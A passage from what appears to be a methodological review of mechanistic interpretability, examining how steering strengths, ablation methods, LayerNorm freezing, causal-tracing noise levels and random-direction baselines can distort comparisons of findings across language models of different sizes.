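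The two studies had different results for random vectors. Zou and colleagues found that accuracy was below chance for random directions of the same length as the concept vectors, so size alone was not enough for a model to locate a disturbance. Rubin and colleagues used random directions in half of their trials. Overall accuracy was 89.6%, so the model located at least 79% of the random injections even if it located every concept vector. Their injections were four times the typical norm and at the first layer, where a large enough disturbance may be detectable whatever its direction.

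*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses feature norms instead, with strengths 1, 2, 4 and 8 in Gemma 3 27B. Strength 4 at layer 37 of 62 gave the best results. The vectors there had an average length of 4,664, so strength 4 added a vector about 18,700 long, 75 times the maximum in the grid for the Llama and Gemma 4 models. That grid, which scales unit vectors by 1 to 250, would almost certainly have missed the effect at this layer.

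Even at the best setting, detection ranged from 0% for 63 of the 500 concepts to at least 90% for 55 of them. The range of useful strengths can also shift when researchers modify a model. After they removed the direction that controls refusal, the model detected 63.8% of injections at strength 2, compared with 10.8% before. The modified model became less coherent at higher strengths, so comparing the two versions only at strength 4 could have hidden much of this improvement.

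*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) used a raw strength of 2.5 for Llama-3.3-70B and 10 for Qwen2.5-72B, although both models have 80 layers and received the injection at the same ones. Using either value for both models would have put one of them a factor of four away from its chosen strength. The paper used 20 for the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so the required strength does not simply rise with model size.

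The choice of prompt can hide an ability, just as the range of strengths can. In the 32B model, injecting a concept into an earlier message raised the probability of answering "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states, the probability rose to 39.9%, with 0.8% false positives. The same document lowered accuracy in Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2% to 37.9%, mostly because the model began to report injections that had not happened. If a comparison had used one prompt for all models, their ranking could have depended on which prompt it used.

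### Recovery from steering

McKenzie and colleagues adjusted the strength more closely when they studied models that interrupt a steered answer and return to the question. They asked a model to explain everyday topics while steering it towards an unrelated feature, such as body positions during a question about probability. Another language model split each response into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started again, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100.

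For each feature, the researchers searched for the strength at which first attempts scored 30 on average. Llama-3.3-70B made more than one attempt in 7.4% of responses, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. Such improvement occurred in less than 1% of responses from Llama-3.1-8B and from Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

They then tried the same strength for all features in the 70B model, at ten levels around the average threshold. The rate of repeated attempts now peaked at 2.7%, and successful recovery peaked at 1.0%. A strength that works for one feature may have almost no effect for another and make the model produce gibberish for a third, so each level suits only some features. Researchers who used one strength for all features might have concluded that the 70B model recovers hardly more often than the small ones. Each level had only about 226 responses,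 so 1.0% is roughly two recoveries and the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

The strength was set by its effect, so a simple mismatch of units is unlikely to explain the gap between models. A difference in residual norm or feature vector length would change the strength needed to reach a score of 30, but not the score itself. The models are still only approximately matched, because first attempts tended to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed. An average of 30 could come from three good answers and seven failures or from ten mediocre answers, so models with the same average may have had different numbers of failures to recover from.

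The calibration does not correct for depth. The researchers steered the 70B model at layer 33 of 80, or 41% depth, and the other models at 48% to 62%. That left 47 layers after the injection in the 70B model and 13 in the 8B model. They chose layer 33 because it gave better results than layer 50, where the 70B model's sparse autoencoder was trained. They suggest that earlier injections leave more computation for correcting the disturbance. If so, some of the 70B model's advantage may come from the choice of layer. Repeating the test at about 60% depth in that model would show how much.

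The measure also counts only explicit restarts, so a smaller model that drifts back to the question without comment scores zero. Even without steering, the 70B model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases when the researchers gave it the beginning of an off-topic answer, which is more often than with steering. The smaller models may just be less likely to write "wait" after a bad answer. McKenzie and colleagues accept that with five models from two families, they cannot separate the effect of scale from those of architecture and training.

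### Features that never reach the threshold

Some studies fix the size of an effect and measure the strength needed to produce it. *Look Before You Steer* reports the smallest coefficient at which a feature raises the refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. The coefficients tested ranged from 0.25 to 20. If none of them is enough, we know only that the feature did not reach the threshold at the coefficients tested. The share of such features in Gemma 2 depends strongly on which layers are compared.

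| Gemma 2 model | Layer | Relative depth | Features that never reached the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 20 | 77% | 12% |
| 9B | 20 | 48% | 2.7% |
| 2B | 22 | 85% | 27% |
| 9B | 36 | 86% | 46% |

Which model seems easier to steer depends on whether they are compared at the same layer number or the same relative depth. At layer 20, the 9B model seems easier to steer, and the study suggests that its refusal features respond more readily. But layer 20 is near the end of the 2B model and in the middle of the 9B model. At almost equal relative depth, in the last two rows, the 9B model has more unresponsive features.

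A feature can also miss the threshold because the coefficients were too strong. The study detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which rarely appear in the garbled text that strong coefficients can produce. At a coefficient of 20, this method agreed with an independent judge on only half of the responses. If a feature works at a coefficient of 7 but produces nonsense at 10, the study would count it as never reaching the threshold, because the grid jumps from 5 to 10. The paper recommends calibrating the grid separately for each layer, and smaller steps between coefficients would help detect such features.

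Leaving out the unresponsive features distorts the average. Among features that reached the threshold at layer 20, the mean coefficient was 3.39 in the 2B model and 4.25 in the 9B model, which makes the larger model look harder to steer. But the 2B mean leaves out the most difficult 12% of features, while the 9B mean leaves out only 2.7%. The median is safer because it can include unresponsive features as needing a coefficient above 20, even though their exact values are unknown. Counted this way, the median at layer 20 is 3 in the 2B model and about the same in the 9B model.

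## Ablation: the strength that is not stated

A steering experiment at least has a coefficient that readers can question. Researchers who ablate an attention head report which head they removed and what they replaced its output with, but usually not how far this moved the activation.

### How far an ablation moves the activation

Besides zero and mean ablation, researchers use resample ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on some other text. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls resampling probably the most principled of these, because the model actually produces the inserted values.

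To compare their sizes, split the output into a constant part m, which is its average, and a part that varies from text to text. Let V be the average squared length of the varying part. The average squared distance between the original output and its replacement is then

- ‖m‖² + V for zero ablation,
- V for mean ablation,
- 2V for resample ablation, which removes one varying part and inserts an unrelated one.

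The table gives the square roots of these values for two made-up heads.

| Ablation | Head with a large constant part (‖m‖ = 3, V = 1) | Head with a small constant part (‖m‖ = 0.5, V = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Resample | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Zero ablation removes a head's entire output, while mean ablation removes only the varying part, which is 10% of the squared length in the first head and 80% in the second. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) counts removing less as an advantage of mean and resample ablation, since it leaves generic processing such as grammar in place.

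If the two heads came from models of different sizes, zero ablation would move one almost three times as far as the other, while mean ablation would move both the same distance. Dividing the distance by the residual norm gives ablation's equivalent of relative strength.

The damage from an ablation depends on more than how far it moves the activation. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, searched for the constant replacement that harms the model least. They used GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the best constant did 33% as much damage as the mean, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero. The mean is the closest constant to a component's outputs on average, so the best constant moves the activation at least as far but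 does less damage. Li and Janson attribute the mean's extra damage to "spoofing", in which the replacement gives later layers misleading information about the text.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found the opposite order for two of these methods in image networks, where zeroing units did much less damage than setting them to their mean. Units in such networks are often inactive, so zero may have been a more typical value for them than the mean.

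### Normalisation amplifies what is left

Ablation also changes the residual norm, which affects the whole output of the final normalisation. Rushing and Nanda (2024) examined the consequences in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct next token without passing through any later component. When they ablated single heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, the logit often fell by less than the direct effect, a difference they call self-repair.

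Part of it comes from later components that change their behaviour, and part from normalisation. To isolate normalisation, they consider a head in the last layer of a model that runs attention and MLP in parallel, so that only the final normalisation reads the head's output. Let r be the final residual stream, S the factor that normalisation divides it by, and L the direction that stands for the correct token. S is proportional to the residual norm. Without ablation,

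logit = (r · L) / S

Ablation adds a change ΔH to the stream, and the factor becomes S′. The new logit is

(r + ΔH) · L / S′ = (S/S′)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE

where ΔDE = (ΔH · L)/S is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the old factor. Subtracting the original logit gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE

Ablation usually shrinks the norm, so S/S′ is usually above 1 and the first term is positive when the logit is positive. Rushing and Nanda suggest this happens because a head's output tends to point partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, especially when several components predict the same token. Replacing the output with one from unrelated text does not restore the lost norm.

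Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Then

Δlogit = 0.02 × 15 + 1.02 × (−0.5) = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21

A 2% change in the norm has hidden more than half of the head's direct effect. This agrees with the earlier result that normalisation removes any change parallel to the residual stream. Shortening the stream by 2% lowers the logit by about 2%, or 0.29, and normalisation restores that amount. The remaining 0.21 comes from the perpendicular part of the head's output. The word "repair" therefore overstates this effect, which Rushing and Nanda think is a side effect of the mathematics.

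The amplification applies to every token's logit. If the researcher measures the difference between the correct token's logit and a rival's logit of 12, the first term contributes only 0.02 × 3 = 0.06. The amplification therefore affects the difference between two similar logits much less than it affects a single logit.

Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio S/S′ for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 for 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zeroing another head in the same model shortened the residual stream by around 5%. In the example above, that would make S/S′ about 1.053 and Δlogit about +0.26, so removing a head that supported the correct token would raise that token's logit. Rushing and Nanda observed such increases in practice. For one head in GPT-2 Small,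 though, all three types of ablation changed the norm by similar amounts.

Across models, they estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. This figure is rough, because it covers only the tokens with the largest direct effects and because they capped each token's value between 0 and 100%, as the uncapped averages were too extreme to interpret. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity. A difference of a few percentage points between two model sizes on this measure would mean very little.

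### Comparing sizes with normalisation frozen or free

Researchers can freeze normalisation during an ablation by reusing the factor S from the unmodified run. In the last-layer case, the formula then reduces to Δlogit = ΔDE. Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing normalisation or avoiding zero ablation.

The choice can create or remove a trend across model sizes. In both rows of this table, three models of increasing size each have a head whose direct effect falls by 0.5.

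| What differs between the models | Δlogit, frozen | Δlogit, free |
|---|---|---|
| Correct token's logit is 10, 15, 20 (S/S′ = 1.02) | −0.50, −0.50, −0.50 | −0.31, −0.21, −0.11 |
| S/S′ is 1.03, 1.02, 1.01 (logit = 15) | −0.50, −0.50, −0.50 | −0.07, −0.21, −0.36 |

In the first row, the head seems to matter less as models grow, because the larger models predict the token more confidently and normalisation has more to amplify. In the second, the head seems to become important with scale, because it supplies a smaller share of the residual stream in the larger models. Both situations are plausible. Larger models tend to be more confident, and they also tend to have more heads, each of which writes a smaller part of the total. (A smaller share would normally reduce the direct effect too, so real trends would be less tidy than these.)

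Freezing the normalisation can also distort the measured effect. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the frozen estimate of each head's direct effect in GPT-2 Small with the effect of subtracting the head's output from the final stream and normalising again. The two differed by 49% of the average effect. They also fine-tuned all four GPT-2 sizes to work with a fixed factor in place of LayerNorm, and in the small model the discrepancy dropped to zero. These models could serve as a series in which frozen and free normalisation are the same, although they are more overconfident than the originals.

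Their work also shows how a frozen ablation can miss an effect. Three neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 Medium add nearly the same amount to every token's logit, which barely affects the probabilities unless it also changes the norm. Mean-ablating these neurons increased prediction error in the original model but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. Freezing normalisation in the original would therefore probably hide their effect and produce a false null. It is safer to run each ablation both with normalisation frozen and with it free. The frozen result measures what the head writes towards the answer, and the free result measures what the output loses without the head.

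Freezing normalisation does not remove self-repair by later components. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three heads in GPT-2 Small that mainly copy the correct name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. The logit gap between the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads raised their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. The researchers then scored every other head by how much its own ablation effect grew once the three were gone. A known backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, and 98% with normalisation frozen.

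The strength of the ablation did not explain the backups either. Gong and colleagues found other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage and changed the output by a similar amount, but did not expose the backup heads. If backups were more common in larger models, ablating one head at a time would make heads look less important as models grow, even with normalisation frozen.

### Counts and fractions of components

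When researchers ablate many components at once, the number they remove is another measure of the intervention's strength. They can remove the same number or the same fraction from every model, and these choices differ because larger models usually have more components.

In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) forbade Llama 2 chat models to say a word and then asked for a fact whose answer was that word. To find the components that suppressed the answer, they took a run that forbade a different word and replaced its component outputs with those from the run that forbade the answer, starting with the most influential. They counted how many replacements were needed to suppress the answer as strongly as replacing every component's output did. This is patching, not ablation, and they did not let the replacements affect later components, but the counting works the same way.

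| Llama 2 chat model | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components needed | 35 | 36 | 34 |
| Components in total | 1,057 | 1,641 | 5,201 |
| Share needed | 3.3% | 2.2% | 0.65% |

Wang and colleagues give the total for the 7B model, which counts the embedding, 1,024 heads and 32 MLPs. The other totals come from the same sum for a model with 40 layers of 40 heads each and one with 80 layers of 64 heads each.

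The count stays flat as model size increases, while the share falls by a factor of five. The count measures how many parts a researcher must study to explain the behaviour, and by that standard the 70B model is no harder to explain than the 7B model. The share measures how concentrated the behaviour is, and by that standard the largest model is much more specialised. Neither measures how far the replacements moved the residual stream. The count also treats an MLP as one component at every size, although MLPs are much larger in the 70B model. The strength of the suppression differed too, as forbidding the answer cut its odds by a factor of about 1,100 at 7B, 18,000 at 13B and 6,000 at 70B.

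Pythia models show a different combination, a rising count and a falling share. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected components, that kept at least 80% of a model's performance on four simple tasks. Circuits tended to contain more components in larger models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the circuit's share of all connections fell from 30.9% in Pythia-70M to 2.8% in Pythia-1.4B. The tasks and methods differ, but the two results are compatible. Pythia-1B was an exception to the falling share, at 9.1% compared with 4.4% for the smaller Pythia-410M. This may be because Pythia-1B has fewer connections in total, since it has only 128 heads and Pythia-410M has 384.

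The number of components in a circuit also depends on the type of ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a circuit needs more components to keep its performance when researchers replace everything outside it with zeros instead of mean values. Circuit sizes from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same replacement.

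The choice of how many heads to analyse can partly produce a constant fraction. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) concludes that 17 to 19% of heads do identifiable specialised work regardless of model size, based on 27 of 144 heads in Pythia-160M and 65 of 384 in Pythia-410M. But the analysis classified only the 30 top-ranked heads in the smaller model and the top 80 in the larger one. That is 20.8% of the heads in each, so neither result could have exceeded 20.8%. If the analysis had stopped at 30 heads in both models, the result for the larger one could have been at most 7.8%. A cutoff derived from the shape of the ranking gave 16% and 18%, which is better evidence for a stable fraction, though from only two Pythia sizes.

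*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) studied how twelve models learn a task from examples in the prompt. It compared induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, with function vector heads, which carry a summary of the task. Yin and Steinhardt ablated a fraction of each model's heads, mean-ablating between 1% and 20% of them, starting with the highest-scoring of each type. Removing function vector heads hurt performance more, and the difference grew with model size.

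Within each model, Yin and Steinhardt removed equally many heads of each type, so the unit cannot explain why function vector heads mattered more, but it could affect how the gap widens with model size. Ablating 2% of heads removes one head from Pythia-70M and about 20 from Pythia-6.9B. If a task relies on only a few function vector heads at any model size, this ablation would miss most of them in the small model and remove all of them in the large one. Yin and Steinhardt published the curves for all twelve models, so anyone can replot them against the number of heads removed and see whether the gap still widens.

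Ablating the same number of heads in every model can remove a very different share of each model's total. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) mean-ablated the five strongest induction heads in every model and measured how much of the benefit from a repeated block of text disappeared. The loss ranged from 3.6% to 63.7%. Five heads are 0.5% of the total in Pythia-2.8B but would be 10% in Pythia-70M, so a small loss in a large model may only mean that other heads perform the same function.

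The choice of heads can matter far more than their number. In Pythia-2.8B, removing 443 heads associated with induction destroyed 97.1% of the benefit, while removing 443 of the other heads destroyed 2.9%.

### Language ablations in 17 models

Wu and colleagues' steering results depended on the measurement procedure, and they found a similar problem when they ablated neurons. They ranked MLP neurons by how strongly each seemed to support Chinese or English, set the top fraction to zero, and measured the rise in prediction error on new sentences in both languages. They counted a language as localised if removing its neurons raised the error significantly more in that language than in the other.

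The first test ranked neurons by activation times gradient, which estimates how much each neuron affects the prediction error. A repeat of the test in nine models used a simpler ranking, the difference in a neuron's activation between the two languages.

| Ranking method | Chinese localised | English localised |
|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 17 of 17 models | 5 of 17 models |
| Difference in activation | 7 of 9 models | 7 of 9 models |

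Under the second ranking, each language passes in seven of nine models, so the asymmetry between the languages disappears, although Wu and colleagues describe this as a reversal. Someone who used only the first ranking would have concluded that Chinese has its own neurons and English mostly does not. The results under the first ranking better support a weaker claim, that the ablations harm the targeted language more than the other. This was true in all 17 models when Wu and colleagues added the results for the two languages together.

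The fraction of neurons removed mattered less than the ranking. The Chinese effect was stable as that fraction varied from 0.05% to 1%. But the trend with model size depended on the model family. In Qwen3, the extra harm to Chinese fell from 3.3 at 0.6 billion parameters to 1.0 at 14 billion, then rose to 2.8 at 32 billion. In Llama 3, it rose from 6.0 at 1 billion to 9.8 at 8 billion, then fell to 8.8 at 70 billion. With only 12 test sentences per language, small differences between models are probably noise.

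The size of the ablation may also have differed between models and between rankings. Zeroing a neuron changes it by its full activation, and both rankings favour neurons with large activations. The control ablation removed the same number of random neurons, which typically have smaller activations, so it probably changed the MLP's output less. A fairer control would match the length of that change. Wu and colleagues suggest mean ablation as a further check, which would help here because replacing a consistently high activation with its mean changes it less than setting it to zero.

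## Activation patching and random perturbations

When a researcher patches between two prompts, such as the ones about the Colosseum and the Louvre, the prompts determine the size of the change. Causal tracing, a version of patching, needs only one prompt. The researcher creates the second run by adding random noise to the first, so must choose how much noise to add.

### How causal tracing works

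In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed the method to find where a model recalls facts. They ran a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". In the first, clean run, they saved all activations. In the second, corrupted run, they added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), which made "Seattle" less likely. In the third run, they kept the noise but restored the activation at one layer and token to its value from the clean run. If "Seattle" became likely again, that activation carried information that later layers could turn into the answer.

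Writing P for the probability of the right answer in each run, the method compares two quantities:

damage = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

recovery = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

On 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27% to about 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of the roughly 18.6 percentage points lost. At the same token, restoring the MLP outputs of ten consecutive layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall the fact when the model processes the end of the subject's name.

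### What three standard deviations holds constant

They gave the noise a standard deviation of 3σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the embeddings' entries. Many later studies use the same level.

This is a relative unit. If the embedding's entries average about zero, the noise is three times as long as the embedding at any width and turns it by about 72 degrees.

For their larger models, Meng and colleagues set the noise by hand, using a standard deviation of 0.025 in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 0.03 in GPT-NeoX (20 billion) "to match embedding magnitudes". They don't state what multiples of σ these values are. They mention no separate values for GPT-2 Medium and Large, so they presumably used 3σ there too.

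A constant ratio of noise to embedding does not guarantee constant damage. Along its own direction, the original embedding contributes its whole length, about σ√n at width n, while the noise typically contributes 3σ. The original word therefore stands out from the noise by a factor of √n/3, which is 11 at a width of 1,024 and 30 at a width of 8,192. A wider model could withstand 3σ noise better for this reason alone, even if it stored facts in the same way. (Models don't train on noisy embeddings, so they may not make use of this advantage.)

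In some models, all embeddings may share a large common component, which raises σ but doesn't help distinguish one word from another. If that component makes up half of the embeddings' squared length, the noise is 4.2 times as long as the part that distinguishes words, instead of 3 times.

### How sensitive the result is to the noise level

Meng and colleagues also tried weaker noise in GPT-2 XL. At 1σ, the damage was so small that recovery was hard to measure. Uniform noise between −3σ and 3σ, which has a standard deviation of 1.7σ, did enough damage for tracing but less than Gaussian noise at 3σ. Damage therefore rises substantially between 1σ and 3σ, so a small difference in robustness between two models could produce a large difference in damage.

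Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with noise only slightly weaker than 3σ, a model can still give the correct answer. They attribute this finding to Zhang and Nanda (2023), *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, but that paper reports results only at 3σ. The tests at 1σ and 1.7σ are better evidence that the noise level matters, though they don't show that a slight reduction is enough for the model to give the correct answer.

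*NoisyCoconut* (2026) reports full curves for a related intervention, adding random noise to the hidden states at up to 50 times the activation's length. In every model tested, accuracy was nearly flat at first, then fell steeply and levelled off near chance. With noise at 20% of the activation's length, accuracy stayed within 2 to 5% of its normal value. If the steep fall begins at different ratios in two models, the same noise level can greatly reduce accuracy in one and barely change it in the other.

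No comparable set of curves seems to exist yet for causal tracing across a model series. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) varied the noise in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, but not across a model series, and only after fixing which parts of the model to test. The overall pattern of their results stayed the same.

Their main experiments used 3σ in two mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many parallel MLPs. They kept only facts for which the noise did enough damage and the answers were single tokens. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 65.6% of the scanned facts passed, compared with 44.1% in Mixtral-8x7B. The filter ensures that the corruption worked, but it also means that each model is tested on different facts. If larger models resist noise better, the filter would keep mainly the facts that noise disrupts most easily in those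 models.

A poor choice of prompt can also make a recall site seem to emerge with scale. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) describes a 3σ trace in six models, and only Pythia-12B gave a meaningful result. The paper rightly treats the smaller models' results as uninformative, because those models gave "Seattle" a negligible probability even without noise, which left nothing to damage or restore. A plot of recovery against size would make factual recall seem to appear at 12 billion parameters, but Meng and colleagues found the same early site in GPT-2 Medium, which has 334 million.

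### Noise compared with token replacement

Token replacement is the two-prompt alternative, as in the example with the Colosseum and the Louvre, with subjects of the same length in tokens.

Zhang and Nanda compared replacement with 3σ noise on 145 pairs of facts. In GPT-2 XL, restoring the middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token had a peak effect two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that almost disappeared with replacement.

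They also looked for the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. With logit difference as the metric, the two methods selected the same heads except one, which only noise selected. With probability as the metric, noise missed two of the five helpful heads that replacement found, and it marked two additional heads as harmful. On a task where the model must give a year later than a given one, the two methods selected mostly different heads.

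Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms as well as removing information. The heads that copy the correct name normally give it an average of 58% of their attention. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, at 26% and 21%. With replacement, they kept their usual pattern but attended to the other name. Restoring the output of the heads that guide them recovered the full logit difference after replacement but only about half of it after noise.

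The two corruptions also differed in strength, so some of the disagreement could come from the amount of damage instead of its kind. The correct name had an average probability of 48% in the clean run, 13% with noise and 3% with replacement. A head that lowers this probability can therefore lower it by at most 3 points after replacement, but by up to 13 after noise. This explains why replacement missed one harmful head when the metric was probability.

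No fixed factor would convert noise results into replacement results. In GPT-J, on addition and subtraction, replacement gave peaks up to four times as sharp as those from noise, the reverse of the result for facts in GPT-2 XL. On multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same results. A trend across model sizes is therefore hard to interpret if some of its points come from noise and others from replacement.

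Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement whenever suitable prompts exist. Replacement also helps when comparing model sizes, because models that share a tokeniser receive exactly the same change in text and nobody has to choose a noise level.

### Recovery as a share of the damage

Recovery in percentage points depends on how much damage there was to undo. Meng and colleagues compared models from 334 million to 20 billion parameters and noted that some effects were stronger in the very large ones. The accompanying text doesn't give the damage in each model, so the larger effects might only reflect greater damage.

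Many researchers therefore divide one by the other:

normalised recovery = [P(restored) − P(corrupted)] / [P(clean) − P(corrupted)]

A value of 0 means restoring the activation had no effect, and 1 means it repaired all the damage. For layer 15 of GPT-2 XL, the averages above give 8.7/18.6, or 0.47.

In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) use this measure to compare ordinary language models with ones that fill in masked words over several passes. They estimate σ separately in each model, but the damage from 3σ noise still "varies widely across models", so they normalise.

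Normalising can reverse a trend. In this made-up example, the clean probability is the same at every size, but noise does less damage to the larger models.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean probability | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Corrupted probability | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Damage, in points | 50 | 40 | 25 |
| Recovery from component A, in points | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Normalised recovery, A | 40% | 50% | 80% |
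| Recovery from component B, in points | 20 | 18 | 15 |
| Normalised recovery, B | 40% | 45% | 60% |

As models get larger, Component A's effect stays the same in points but doubles when normalised. Component B's effect shrinks in points but grows when normalised. Someone who saw only the normalised values might report that factual recall becomes more localised as models grow, when the noise had only disrupted the larger models less.

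With token replacement, normalising can create a decline instead. Zhang and Nanda report the average clean logit difference for three models on their pairs of facts. Each prompt in a pair also serves as the corrupted version of the other, so the corrupted average is the negative of the clean average, and the gap between the two is twice the clean value. The last row shows the share of the gap a component would recover if it added 2 to the logit difference in every model.

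| | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.8 billion | 1.5 billion | 6 billion |
| Clean logit difference | 5.88 | 6.85 | 7.36 |
| Clean minus corrupted | 11.8 | 13.7 | 14.7 |
| Share recovered by adding 2 | 17% | 15% | 14% |

The component would seem to matter less in larger models only because those models are more confident. The choice between points and shares depends on the mechanism. The unnormalised logit difference directly shows a component adding a fixed amount to the answer's logit, but the normalised value is more appropriate if the component carries a fixed share of the information the corruption removed. Publishing the clean, corrupted and restored values lets readers calculate both.

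Park and Jo also controlled for confidence by comparing models only on facts with similar clean probabilities. The diffusion models' recovery peak was still weaker at every level of clean probability, so differences in confidence don't explain the gap. The same check would also be useful for a model series, though equal clean probabilities don't ensure equal damage.

### When the denominator is close to zero

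Normalised recovery becomes unstable when the noise hardly changes the answer. Suppose that for nine out of ten facts, the noise does 40 points of damage and restoring an activation recovers 10, or 25%. For the tenth, the noise does 1 point of damage and the restored run ends up 6 points above the corrupted one, which gives 600%. The average is then 82.5%, more than three times the typical value. With two such facts out of ten, it would be 140%. If the noise does little damage on more facts in larger models, the average could rise steeply with size for this reason alone.

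In real data, the signs of this problem are values far above 1, an average well above the median, and large negative values on facts where noise slightly raised the probability of the answer. Dividing total recovery by total damage avoids most of it. In the example with one unusual fact, this gives 96/361, or 27%.

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) used 3σ noise to trace how a model weighs conflicting sources when it estimates a number. Some normalised values exceeded 1, so they replaced everything below the 5th percentile or above the 95th with the values at those percentiles. This limits the influence of near-zero denominators, but it doesn't help much if they affect more than a tenth of the cases. A separate behavioural measure has a denominator that shrinks as the sources agree more closely, so they draw conclusions only from cases with the same level of agreement,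 where the denominator is the same.

The choice of denominator also affects the results. For the arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, Zhang and Nanda also tried a metric from earlier work that divides by the corrupted probability. Token replacement usually made that probability tiny, so the metric exaggerated the effect and showed an extremely sharp peak. Noise left the probability larger, so the exaggeration was much smaller.

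### Random directions of equal length

Researchers use random vectors as controls for more than steering. In 2024, Wes Gurnee used them to test sparse autoencoders in GPT-2 small. Replacing an activation with the autoencoder's inexact reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. The errors seemed pathological, as if the autoencoders were missing something unusually important.

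Lee and Heimersheim (*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, 2024) repeated the test with a different baseline. Gurnee's random directions were isotropic (equally likely to point anywhere), whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim instead drew two random vectors from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and used the difference between them. At the same length, these directions changed the predictions more than isotropic ones did. At layer 6, they had nearly the same effect as the reconstruction errors, so the errors no longer looked pathological. But the match varied a lot between layers, so the choice of baseline doesn't fully explain the errors' effect.

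The baseline also changed the result for individual autoencoder features. All of them had a larger effect than isotropic directions, which suggests that autoencoders find directions the model uses. Compared with covariance-matched directions, some features had a larger effect and others had a smaller one, depending on the type of autoencoder and how many features it typically activates at once.

Two perturbations of equal length can affect a model's later layers by very different amounts. GPT-2 small has a width of 768. Suppose that 32 directions contain 75% of the variance in its activations and that later layers respond only to those directions. An isotropic perturbation has 32/768, or about 4%, of its squared length in them. A covariance-matched perturbation has 75%, which is 18 times as much.

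At a width of 8,192 with the same 32 directions, the isotropic share is 0.4% and the ratio rises to 192. The gap between a feature and its isotropic control can therefore widen with model size, as in the earlier Paris direction example, even if both are the same fraction of the residual norm. Larger models probably use more than 32 directions, which would reduce the effect, but a covariance-matched baseline is still safer for comparing models of different sizes.

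Meng and colleagues found the same difference in causal tracing. Besides the usual noise, they tried noise with the same mean and covariance as the embeddings. This noise should be about as long as a typical embedding, and about a third as long as 3σ noise, but it did enough damage for tracing. Isotropic noise at 1σ, which has about the same length, did almost no damage. One plausible reason is that covariance-matched noise resembles the embedding of another word, so it interferes with the directions that later layers use to tell words apart.

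The choice of target can also bias a baseline. An earlier study moved each activation x towards a random activation y, along the direction y − x. Because this direction includes −x, the perturbation partly erases the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim found that perturbations along such directions changed the predictions more than perturbations along directions without the −x term.

Normalisation may explain part of this. If the residual stream has norm 100, adding a perpendicular vector of length 80 turns it by 39 degrees. Moving it the same distance towards a perpendicular activation of norm 100 turns it by 52 degrees, because the original component also shrinks. At a length of 20, the added vector turns it more, by 11 degrees compared with 9, so this explanation works only for long perturbations.

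### Absolute and relative steps

Researchers can also perturb an activation gradually and record where the output changes most sharply. Each step can have a fixed length or cover a fixed share of the distance to a target. The second unit differs from relative strength, which is a share of the residual norm.

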